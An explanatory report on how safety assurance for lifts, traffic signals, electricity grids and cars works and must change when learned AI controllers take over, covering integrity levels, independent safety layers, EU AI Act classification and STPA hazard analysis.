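# Assuring the safety of lifts, cars, electricity grids and traffic signals controlled by AI

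## How lifts, signals, grids and cars are kept safe now

Safety assurance means giving other people justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lifts, traffic signals, electricity grids and cars each have a long-established way of doing this. The four ways differ, but all were developed for controllers with rules that one engineer wrote down and another can read. The controller was a relay circuit, a timing plan or a program. Developers now give some of that control to software that learns its behaviour from data. Such software may choose which lift car answers a call, extend a green light, dispatch a battery or steer a car. How the assurance has to change depends on what the existing methods assume.

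### The basic terms

Safety engineers use a few ordinary words in narrow senses. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", following international standards. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with how severe it would be. A lift shaft is the same hazard whether its landing door is locked or missing, but the risk is much higher when the door is missing. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text, that risk never reaches zero, so an authority, a company or society at large has to decide how much of it to tolerate.

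A safety function, such as stopping a lift that runs too fast, is one whose failure can directly lead to harm. Many safety functions work by putting the system into a safe state, a condition it can enter on failure in which nobody is in immediate danger. A lift is in a safe state when the car is stationary with its doors shut. The fallback is whatever takes over when the controller fails or someone switches it off. It may be a simpler program, a person or the safe state itself.

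Assurance produces evidence and argument. Certification is a formal decision on them, in which an authorised body confirms in writing that a product meets stated requirements. A certificate therefore covers only the requirements that someone thought to write down. European Union law on lifts uses the term "conformity assessment" for the process of demonstrating whether a lift meets the essential health and safety requirements.

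### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable devices carry out. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. Many industries have their own version of it. Manufacturers also use it directly and usually have an outside firm, such as one of the TÜV companies, certify the product.

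The standard gives each safety function a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. The level limits how often the function may fail dangerously, and the way this is measured depends on how often the function is needed. For a function needed only in an emergency that happens less than once a year on average, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. For a function in frequent or constant use, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour. According to the HSE, Britain's safety regulator, constant use is treated separately because a failure of the function is then enough to make the system unsafe or to force another protective system to act.

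| SIL | Rare demand: probability of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

For rare demand the arithmetic is short:

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failing when needed

In Lundteigen's example, a safety function has to prevent an accident once a year and fails 0.5% of the time, so an accident happens about once in 200 years. That failure rate puts the function in SIL 2. SIL 4 is so demanding that some industries rule it out as unrealistic, but railway signalling depends on it.

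These figures cover only random hardware failures, which come from wear and ageing (a contact welds shut, a spring breaks). Engineers can estimate the rates of these failures from test and field data. Systematic failures come from mistakes such as a wrong specification, a software error or a botched repair. These mistakes can go unnoticed until particular conditions trigger a failure, and nobody can calculate a trustworthy failure rate beforehand. According to the IEC (2022), systematic failures were the reason for inventing the SIL. The higher the level, the stricter the rules on how people specify, write and check the system. At every level, IEC 61508 highly recommends a programming style that avoids hard-to-verify features such as recursion and pointers, and from SIL 3 upwards it adds automated checking of error-prone code.

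The British regulator examined where such mistakes entered in 34 control-system incidents, and the IEC reproduces its figures. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The ranking is still useful because learned controllers cause the most trouble in specification and later changes.

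### The protection in each system

A lift car can fall, run away or move while someone stands in the doorway. Safety gear, a brake on the car that holds it if the rope fails, protects against falls. Elisha Otis demonstrated it in New York in 1853, according to Elevator World's *Lifts in the New Millennium* (2022). In a modern lift, an overspeed governor usually triggers the gear. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires the device against free fall to be independent of the ropes, and every movement of the lift to depend on safety devices in a separate electrical circuit. Installers traditionally build that circuit as a chain of contacts on the doors, the governor and other parts. If any contact opens, the motor loses power and the spring-loaded brake closes, whatever the controller commands. Before the lift goes on the market,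 a notified body, an organisation that an EU country designates for this purpose, must assess whether it conforms to the Directive. National authorities are then responsible for maintenance and modernisation, as the European Commission explains, but the Directive applies again if the lift is substantially modified.

The electronics at a signalised junction sit in a roadside cabinet. The controller sets which movements get green and for how long. A separate unit, the conflict monitor, measures the voltages on the lamp circuits and forces the junction to flashing or dark signals if incompatible movements get green together. This fallback is less safe than stopping a lift, because drivers still have to cross the junction by giving way to each other. In the United States, no federal body certifies the cabinet. The city, county or state that owns the junction buys equipment to a published specification,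 tests it before switching it on, and has its traffic engineers approve the timing plan. European road authorities also accept each installation themselves, and can refer to European standards for signal controllers.

An electricity grid is never finished, so its safety is judged continuously rather than approved once, although each new power station has to pass tests when it connects. Protective relays measure current and voltage and trip circuit breakers, typically within about a tenth of a second, to disconnect a faulted line or transformer before it damages nearby equipment. The N-1 rule requires the grid to survive the sudden loss of any single major element. Trained operators work around the clock to keep the grid in that condition, and they check it again as the load changes through the day. They can't make the grid safe by switching everything off, because a blackout also endangers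 people. In North America, an industry-wide body called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the reliability standards and certifies individual operators by examination. In the United States, a federal commission approves the standards and makes them binding. In the European Union, a regulation sets the operating rules and national regulators oversee the transmission companies.

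In Europe, new cars need type approval, which means a national authority has a representative vehicle tested against the regulations and approves the type before the maker may sell it. In the United States, makers self-certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests samples afterwards and can order a recall. For the electronics, carmakers on both continents work to ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, a 2023 survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, describes the standard's own grades, which run from ASIL A to ASIL D. Engineers derive the grade from how badly a fault could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how well the driver could still control the car,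 which makes the driver part of the protection.

### What the four have in common

Each system has a written specification of what the equipment must do and must never do, and engineers know how the components fail and roughly how often. Protection is separate from control, so if the controller makes an error, a second device that does not share the error can catch it. The approver judges a fixed design. For example, the certificate for a lift safety component identifies the approved type, and inspectors can compare every later unit with it.

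Lifts and signals match the pattern closely, but grids and cars match it less well. Grid protection is partly equipment and partly people. In a car, the steering and braking electronics are themselves safety functions, and the separate protection is mostly the driver, so a carmaker that removes the driver has to provide that protection another way. Approval at the start also does not guarantee safety later. By a rule of thumb in Elevator World, a lift takes roughly 20 weeks to specify and 20 months to engineer, then runs for about 20 years, yet manufacturers have traditionally focused on the period up to the first inspection.

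### What a learned controller is

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulated experience, whereas a conventional one follows rules written by an engineer. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which are long formulas with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds in examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats this until the errors on a separate set of test examples are small enough. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and people generally can't work them out from the numbers.

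Reinforcement learning is the kind of machine learning that matters most for control. It needs no examples of correct answers. A program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually learns to favour those that bring the most reward over time. At a junction, the agent might observe the queues, choose which signal turns green next, and lose a point for every second that a car waits. Developers usually run this training in a simulator because the agent performs badly at first. The reward shapes what the agent learns, so if it counts cars but leaves out pedestrians, nothing in the training pushes the agent to give pedestrians a green.

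### Which parts of the pattern break

"Incompatible movements must never get green together" is a clear requirement for any controller, including one that learns from data. The IET advises engineers to derive such requirements from the hazards, whatever technology they later choose. With a learned controller, however, engineers can't trace the requirement down to the code. The detailed specification is only implicit in the training data, as Lundteigen puts it, and no reviewer can check it line by line.

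Conventional specifications also have gaps. The IET gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red light, which doesn't cover a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through. But when a conventional system does something unexpected, an engineer can trace the behaviour to the rule that produced it and fix the rule. With a learned controller, it may be hard even to find out which case was missing.

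Errors also become a matter of statistics. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues compare the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent in ordinary AI work with the target for the strictest safety functions, which is on the order of one dangerous failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Accuracy is measured per decision and the safety target per hour, so comparing them requires a decision rate. A controller that makes ten decisions a second and gets 99% of them right makes 360 wrong ones an hour. Most would do no harm, and the next decision would correct many of them. Even so, ordinary gains in accuracy could not close the gap between hundreds of errors an hour and one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The IET thinks testing alone is unlikely to be able to demonstrate even the failure rates that current standards require.

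A trained network normally gives the same output every time it gets the same input, even though its errors are described statistically. Those errors are therefore systematic failures in the sense of IEC 61508, and there may be very many of them, scattered over inputs nobody has tried. How often they occur depends on how often those inputs occur, so any measured error rate holds only for an operating domain, the stated conditions (places, weather, loads, speeds) in which someone claims the system is safe. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use, can raise the error rate even if no part wears out. The IET mentions the change of seasons and the slow degradation of sensors as ordinary causes.

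Certification also assumes that the design stays fixed. An engineer who changes one line of a conventional program can usually tell which functions the change affects. Retraining changes many of the model's parameters at once, so an update meant to improve driving in snow may also alter behaviour on a dry road. To that extent, the retrained controller is a new design that the old certificate does not cover.

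Separate protection carries over best to learned controllers, and much of the practical work on them relies on it. An independent safety layer is a simpler device or program that blocks or overrides dangerous commands, and it works even if nobody understands the controller. However, the IET warns that an AI system may increase the number of demands on the safety system behind it. In the SIL 2 example above, suppose a new learned controller drives the machine to its limit once a month, while the old one did so once a year. The same safety function would then let through an accident about every 17 years instead of every 200. At twelve demands a year, it would also no longer belong in the table's rare-demand column, so its engineers would have to reassess it.

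Engineers had a milder form of this dispute in the 1980s, when programmable controllers arrived. Many safety specialists preferred wired relays. They argued that software was less transparent and too easy to change, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that nobody had an accepted method for developing it. IEC 61508 eventually provided a method, and European lift standards began to allow programmable safety electronics in 2005. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because much of the method consists of keeping the software simple enough to verify in full, and a neural network cannot be kept that simple.

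The standard is being revised. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI in safety functions, while Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe a recommendation against it. Voting on the third edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's commercial standards tracker (*IEC 61508-1 ED3*), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). A draft scope from BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into classes. The new edition would apply directly to the first class, and to the second only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. Until the new edition is published, a developer who wants a learned controller to perform a safety function has no settled text to certify against. This gap doesn't affect a learned controller outside the safety function, though its effect on safety still needs analysis.

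### Two kinds of interface

People use these systems through a simple button, light, pedal or socket, and have learned what to expect from each. The button brings a lift, a green light means that crossing traffic has a red one, pressing the brake pedal harder slows the car more sharply, and the socket delivers power at a steady voltage. A learned controller can change what follows from the button or the light without changing how either looks. A signal that no longer serves the approaches in their usual order may break no safety rule and still endanger a pedestrian who has used the junction for years and steps off the kerb when the side street usually stops. A test of the controller alone would miss this hazard, because it arises from the controller and the pedestrian's habit together.

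At the other kind of interface, the systems rely on each other. A car's camera has to recognise the state of a traffic signal. The signal and the lift need power from the grid, which also has to supply thousands of cars charging at once. For most of these systems' history, a person handled the more delicate of these interfaces. For example, a driver who finds the signals dark slows down and looks, even though no engineer specified this.

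Learned controllers take over some of those connections between systems, and the IET notes that one AI component's output may go straight to another machine and affect whether that machine behaves safely. The protections described above mostly cover only their own system. A conflict monitor can guarantee that two crossing movements never both get green, but it cannot detect that an approaching car has classified a red light as green. The body that approved the signal never examined the car.

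## Deciding what the AI may control and which law applies

The same trained network can suggest an action to a person or send the command straight to a motor. The amount of safety work depends mainly on which it does, so engineers should decide what the AI may control before they plan any tests. In the European Union, that decision also affects which legal duties apply, although the law doesn't classify systems in exactly the same way as engineers do.

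### The ladder of authority

An AI can be given one of four levels of control. At the lowest level, it advises a person. At the second, it optimises within fixed limits. At the third, it commands equipment subject to an independent safety layer. At the highest, it performs the safety function itself.

Grid control rooms use AI on the advisory rung. Machine-learning forecasts of wind and solar output help an operator decide how much spare generation to hold in reserve for a sudden shortfall. Engineers need a record of the forecast errors and should examine difficult days separately, because forecasts that are accurate on average over a year can still be very wrong for an hour when a storm front arrives early. They also need evidence that the operator has enough time and information to reject a bad forecast. If the logs show that operators accept every suggestion within seconds, the AI is commanding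 the grid in practice, and the engineers should assess it on a higher rung.

Lift dispatching belongs on the next rung, where the AI optimises within limits that it cannot change. The dispatcher chooses which lift car answers a call, but it can't release the brake or move the car with the doors open. Engineers have to show that every choice inside the limits is safe, including poor ones, and that something other than the learned software enforces the limits. One useful test is to replace the dispatcher with a program that picks cars at random. Passengers would wait longer, but nobody should be in more danger.

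AI can be given one more level of control over a traffic signal than over lift dispatching. In trials at live junctions, controllers trained by reinforcement learning have chosen which movement gets green next and when that green ends. Unlike the lift dispatcher, such a controller may issue a command that would be dangerous if carried out, and the fixed timings and conflict monitor in the signal cabinet have to block it. Most of the evidence therefore concerns this independent safety layer. Engineers must show that it fails rarely enough and that no single fault, such as a bad power supply, can disable it and cause controller errors at the same time. They must also estimate how often it will have to intervene and list the hazards it can't catch, such as a crossing time too short for a slow walker, which a monitor that only checks for conflicting greens won't detect.

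In a driverless taxi, the AI performs the safety function itself. Trained networks detect pedestrians, and the braking depends on that detection. A carmaker can add a second system that brakes for obstacles, but that system must recognise what is in the road, so it often needs learned software too. The carmaker must then provide evidence that the learned component is reliable enough throughout its operating domain. This evidence is the most expensive on the ladder and the hardest to obtain, because testing alone is unlikely to be enough.

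The sensible choice is the lowest rung that still delivers the benefit. For lifts, that rung is low, because better dispatching can shorten waits without the AI controlling the brakes. A driverless car cannot work on a low rung. Engineers should also assign each function its own rung, since one car may advise on the route, optimise its battery use and brake for pedestrians. The rung measures how directly the AI can cause harm, not how much harm is possible. Bad advice in a grid control room could contribute to a regional blackout, while a bad lift dispatcher mostly wastes people's time.

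### What the international guidance adds

The most detailed published guidance on this choice is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC produced it jointly. It distinguishes three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, like the taxi's pedestrian detector.
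- Conventional protection around equipment that an AI controls, like the signal cabinet around a learned controller.
- AI as a tool for designing or developing a safety function.

The ladder does not cover AI used as a design tool. An engineer might use an AI tool to write part of the program in a lift's safety electronics, or to select the tests for a signal controller. The finished product then contains no AI, but an error introduced by the tool can end up in its safety functions. A buyer who asks only what AI is running in the product will miss this risk.

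ISO/IEC also give an example grading scheme with usage levels from A to D. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system. It splits into A1, where the AI can make automated decisions, and A2, where it can't, for instance because it only runs diagnostics. Level B covers AI used during development and has the same split. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D the AI is separated from the safety function well enough to have no effect on it.

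On this scale the taxi's pedestrian detector is A1, and a lift dispatcher is a candidate for D if engineers can demonstrate the separation. The junction controller's conflict monitor is a separate unit, which suggests D, but separation alone is not enough. If the learned controller triggers the monitor more often than the old timing plan did, the controller belongs at C, and the monitor's failure target needs to be reviewed.

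TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so no one can certify a product against it. IEC 61508 recognises three steps for reducing risk: inherently safe design, then protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 covers only protective devices. Choosing a low rung is closer to inherently safe design, so the guidance in TR 5469 is most useful after someone has made that choice.

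Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it, and it keeps the same three uses. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the worked examples, was still a committee draft on 11 April 2026, when the period for votes and comments closed. National standards bodies can still change the substance of a text at that stage. A delay to TS 22440 would make it hard to use the part of the new IEC 61508 that relies on it.

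### How the EU AI Act treats the four systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, who must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the system, and make it accurate, robust and open to human oversight. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, postponing the high-risk duties and changing which systems they cover.

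AI used in lifts, cars, electricity grids or traffic signals can be classed as high-risk by two routes. The first, Article 6(1), applies if the AI is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the list includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic or the supply of electricity.

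For products in Section A of Annex I, the AI Act applies alongside the product law. Little of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, and the product law is supposed to incorporate the Act's requirements instead. The table shows how the law applies when the AI is a safety component.

| System | Place in the AI Act | Rules for the AI | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Annex I, Section A | AI Act together with the Lifts Directive | 2 August 2028 |
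| Traffic signals | Annex III, road traffic | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Electricity grids | Annex III, electricity supply | AI Act, alongside the grid operating rules | 2 December 2027 |
| Cars | Annex I, Section B | Type-approval law, which is to take up the Act's requirements | No fixed date |
| Machinery (for comparison) | Annex I, Section B since July 2026 | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to come | By 2 August 2028 |

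Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few provisions apply to cars and other products in Section B: the classification rule, an article on real-world testing and a group of mostly technical articles, many of which amend other laws. A carmaker's working requirements will come through type approval, including UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving. The European Parliament and Council expect the vehicle laws to incorporate matching AI requirements "in due course". The timeline in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, is therefore easy to misread, because it gives vehicle safety components as an example of products with duties from 2 August 2028.

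Machinery was in Section A until July 2026. Lawmakers moved it to Section B to avoid overlapping rules and obliged the European Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. Lifts stayed in Section A, so lift makers still face overlapping rules.

The start dates also matter less for equipment already on the market. If a maker lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. A lift maker that launches a learned door sensor in June 2028 could therefore sell the same sensor for years, and would have a reason not to retrain the sensor's model, even if retraining would make the sensor safer. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include most city traffic signals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

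### What counts as a safety component

For all four systems, the legal treatment depends almost entirely on whether the AI is a "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. The amendment added a description of a safety function and an exclusion for AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance. The exclusion does not cover AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, which counts as a safety component whatever else it is for.

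A lift dispatcher falls outside the definition. Its purpose is to shorten waits, and when it fails, people wait longer. It could fall within the definition if the building's owner also used it to choose which floors to clear first in a fire.

A camera at a pedestrian crossing may use a trained network to detect anyone still in the road and hold the traffic at red until they reach the kerb. This system is a safety component because its purpose is to protect people. That purpose is enough by itself, even though a pedestrian the system fails to detect still gets the ordinary crossing time.

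The crossing camera controls only a few seconds of red light, and a system can qualify under the legal test with even less authority. An AI that warns grid operators when the loss of one more line would overload the others is on the advisory rung and controls nothing. It probably still qualifies, because its purpose is to prevent blackouts and damage to equipment. A lift dispatcher does not, even though it moves real lifts. Engineers therefore have to work through the ladder and the legal test separately.

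Junction controllers designed only to reduce delay are hard to classify. Their purpose puts them in the exclusion, but whether they stay there depends on what happens when they fail. A supplier can argue that, with the fixed minimum times and the conflict monitor, any failure only lengthens queues. A critic can answer that those devices don't cover every hazard, such as a change in the usual order of the lights that misleads a pedestrian. The amended articles do not specify whether to judge a failure with or without the surrounding protection. Until the Commission or a court settles this, a supplier who relies on the protection should at least be able to show which failures it covers.

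The provider also decides the intended purpose, so it has an incentive to describe a safety system as an efficiency tool. The rule on dangerous failures limits how far it can do this.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) are meant to help with such cases through practical examples. The draft dates from May 2026, two months before the amended definition became law, so its examples need checking against the new text. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats the meaning of "safety component" in the AI Act as independent of the same term in product laws. The Lifts Directive, for example, lists safety components such as the overspeed governor, but an AI device missing from that list can still be a safety component under the AI Act.

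### The dispute over double certification

The amendment passed the European Parliament by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Industry argued that manufacturers of machines, lifts and similar products already have to prove their safety under product law, and that a second set of requirements for the same part would add documents, and possibly another assessor, without making the product safer. The technical standards meant to explain how to comply were also late, and the European Parliament and Council accepted that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

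The amendment's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, also address the overlap argument. According to them, the AI Act covers risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and attacks on the model, and so complements the product laws without duplicating them. Manufacturers may deal with these risks within the risk and quality management systems they already run. A lift maker also follows the assessment procedure in the Lifts Directive, so it faces a single procedure with added requirements. These requirements create extra work for lift makers, but "double certification" overstates the burden.

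For products in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already protects people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching duty in the AI Act. It must also request standards that serve both the product laws and the AI Act. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, describes this as a way to follow one set of standards instead of two.

A shortage of assessors may be the more practical problem. Under certain conditions, the amendment allows the notified bodies for lifts and other Section A products to assess high-risk AI for 18 months from its entry into force. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the lift rules start to apply. After that, a body will need its own designation under the AI Act to assess learned safety components.

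Critics such as European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties organisations, object that delay leaves a gap in protection. The duties now start 16 months later for uses in Annex III and a year later for products in Annex I. The seriousness of the gap depends on what already protects people in each system. For lifts it is narrow, because the Lifts Directive and its outside assessment apply whether or not the lift contains AI. For traffic signals it is much wider, because no notified body examines a signal controller, the road authority may have little experience with trained software, and a system installed before December 2027 need not comply until 2030. For cars the AI Act sets no end date, although type approval still applies.

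So industry has a better case than EDRi only where a product law with an outside assessor already exists. The amendment doesn't follow this division. It gave machinery the fullest relief from overlap, and it gave the longer delay to traffic signals and grids, where the argument about overlap is weakest.

### The United States

In the United States, no general AI statute covers any of the four systems, so American law has no equivalent of the EU's "safety component" test. Replacing a traffic signal's timing plan with a learned controller, for example, doesn't move the junction into a different legal category. Each system stays with the body that already oversees it, such as the road owner for signals and the federal highway safety agency for cars. State and city authorities inspect lifts, usually against a version of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' A17.1 code.

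This avoids double certification and leaves decisions with people who know the equipment. But nobody has to ask about training data, retraining or the operating domain unless an existing rule requires it. If a learned controller meets a signal specification written for timing plans, the city may have no formal reason to reject it.

An American city that buys such a controller therefore has to address the missing questions in its purchase contract. It can require that minimum green times and clearance times stay in a part of the signal cabinet that the learned software can't change, and that the supplier report every retraining before installing the new version. European cities can use the same clauses now, since the AI Act will not require comparable evidence for signals until December 2027 at the earliest.

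## Listing how a learned controller fails and setting the risk target

After engineers decide what a learned controller may command, they have to work out how its commands could hurt someone and set a limit on how often that may happen. The usual methods for finding hazards start from parts that break. A learned controller can do harm even when every part works, so those methods miss much of the danger.

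### Harm without a broken part

In a traditional hazard analysis, an engineer divides the system into components, asks how each could fail, estimates how often, and combines the results. Failure modes and effects analysis works from component failures to the accidents they could cause, while fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. Both suit the random hardware failures of a lift brake. But Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, point out that dividing a system this way works only if its components behave the same alone as together, and affect each other in direct, known ways.

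One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody wrote it into the software requirements, so the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, software and engines all worked as designed, so a list of component faults would not have included the cause of the crash.

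A junction controller trained only to cut vehicle delay can cause harm in the same way. It might keep pedestrians waiting for four minutes, leading some to cross on red, even though nothing in the system has failed.

Leveson and Thomas's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which treats an accident as a loss of control. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws who commands what and what information comes back. The third step is to list the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in some context. The last step is to ask why the controller might issue them. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four ways for a command to be unsafe:

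- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives an unsafe command.
- It gives a potentially safe command too early or too late.
- It stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They advocate the method and cite workshops of its users as evidence, so their claim should be treated with some caution. STPA also doesn't produce failure rates, so a lift maker still needs an older method to estimate how often the brake spring will fail.

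### One command: green for the side road

Take a junction where a side road meets a main road, with a pedestrian crossing over the side road. A learned controller chooses which movement gets green next. The main hazard is that two road users whose paths cross are in the junction at the same time.

*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on STPA, breaks each unsafe action into four parts: the controller, whether it gives the command, the command and the context. Its example is an operator who opens a train's doors while the train is moving. The context matters most, because opening the doors is safe at almost all other times. Similarly, a traffic signal can safely give green to the side road hundreds of times a day, and the analyst has to find the contexts in which doing so is unsafe.

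| Problem with the command | Dangerous context | Possible harm | Does conventional equipment catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when wrong | The main road still has green | Side-on collision | Yes, the conflict monitor |
| Given when wrong | A slow walker is still on the crossing | A car hits the walker | No, unless a sensor detects people on the crossing |
| Not given | The detector has missed a waiting cyclist | The cyclist rides through on red | Only if the cabinet enforces a maximum wait |
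| Too early | The last main-road cars are still in the junction | Side-on collision | Yes, the fixed clearance time |
| Too late | The side-road queue reaches back over a railway | A train hits a car | Only if the level crossing is linked to the signals |
| Out of order | A regular user expects another movement next | A pedestrian steps out | No |
| Stopped too soon | The first driver has just moved off | The driver brakes and the next car hits the back | Yes, the fixed minimum green |
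| Held too long | People are waiting to cross the side road | Someone crosses on red | Only if the cabinet enforces a maximum green |

Conventional equipment reliably catches three of the eight cases. Each row also gives the engineers a requirement they can test without understanding the network, such as "the side road must not get green while anyone is on its crossing".

The last step of STPA is harder with a learned controller because the analyst has no written rules to read. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments instead. It divides the controller's task into phases, tests the trained agent in each, and disturbs the agent's inputs and surroundings step by step until unsafe actions appear. The test case is a delivery drone in a forest, with phases for flying to a point, avoiding obstacles and landing. The proposed disturbances include blocking up to half the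 field of view, delaying the sensors by up to five frames and adding wind of up to 40 mph.

At the junction, the phases could be the morning peak, a quiet night and the minutes after a power cut. A tester could blind one detector at a time. The results show what the training lacked and where the controller stayed safe, which helps to set its operating domain. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to interpret the results and that the method gives no formal guarantee.

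### Why a learned controller gives a dangerous command

Six types of failure account for many of the unsafe commands that a learned controller gives.

| Failure type | Example | How it shows | What detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A controller trained on summer traffic meets its first snow | Errors cluster in the new conditions | Comparing live inputs with the training data |
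| Corrupted sensor input | Low sun blinds the camera that counts the queue | Commands don't fit what an observer sees at the junction | A second sensor of a different kind, and checks for implausible readings |
| An objective that leaves out a harm | The reward counts cars but not people on foot | Scores improve while more people cross on red | Checking the reward against the hazard list, and measuring each group of users separately |
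| Overconfidence | A car's network labels an overturned lorry "clear road" with 99% confidence | Wrong outputs come with high confidence | Comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy, including on unusual inputs |
| Oscillation between controllers | Two junctions keep reacting to the queues they send each other | Queues swing back and forth under steady demand | Simulating the controllers together, and comparing their logs on one clock |
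| Slow decline | A tree grows across a detector's view over three summers | No single day looks abnormal, but errors rise from year to year | Repeating the acceptance tests and comparing them with the first results |

Distribution shift has the most developed detectors. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, simulated a line of automated vehicles that read speed signs. Their monitor measured how much the camera images differed from the training images, and the vehicles switched to a simpler form of cruise control if the difference was too large. Such a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong outputs. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, mention a fatal crash that resulted from a combination of a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Each is ordinary,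 so a monitor that checked them separately would probably have raised no alarm.

Overconfidence is dangerous because it can keep the fallback from starting. Many designs hand control to a person or a simpler program when the network's confidence is low, so a network that reports high confidence in a wrong output never triggers the handover.

Monitoring a controller's inputs or confidence will not reveal that its objective leaves out a harm, because the controller is doing exactly what its training rewarded. The omission is easiest to find before training, when an engineer can check each row of the hazard table against the reward.

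Oscillation can also occur without a faulty controller. Thomas (2017), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, lists delayed feedback and conflicting commands from another controller among the causes of unsafe actions. Together, these can make two sound controllers keep reacting to each other's actions. Testing each controller alone will not reveal this.

To detect a slow decline in performance, *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) suggests tying an alarm to a specific safety claim. For a system that detects people, the alarm could sound after five missed detections in a row. Counting these misses during use requires a second source of information, because a detector that misses a person doesn't record the miss.

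### Choosing the risk target

Engineers need a risk target as well as a hazard list, because the list doesn't show when they have done enough. Four principles for setting the target are in common use, and they can give different answers. In an invented example, 400 people a year are injured at a large city's signalised junctions, 100 of them pedestrians. After the city installs learned controllers, the total falls to 300, but the number of injured pedestrians rises to 140.

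The change is acceptable under the principle of "fewer harms overall" because a hundred fewer people are hurt. This principle treats injuries to pedestrians and drivers as interchangeable.

Whether a new system is "at least as good as the system replaced" depends on what the assessor compares. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) traces versions of this test through several industries, including a transport rule that a new system be "globally at least equivalent". Read literally, "globally" allows a change to pass if a gain for drivers offsets a loss for pedestrians, but the same change fails if the city applies the test to each group of users.

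The British principle that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" requires the city to keep adding safety measures until the expense or delay of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Longer walking times might prevent most of the extra pedestrian injuries for a few seconds' delay per car. If so, the change doesn't meet the principle until the city adds them, even if the total looks good. To apply the principle, the city needs some estimate of how much risk each measure removes. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should therefore put a figure on software reliability where they can, because if they only follow a standard, they may miss a worthwhile improvement.

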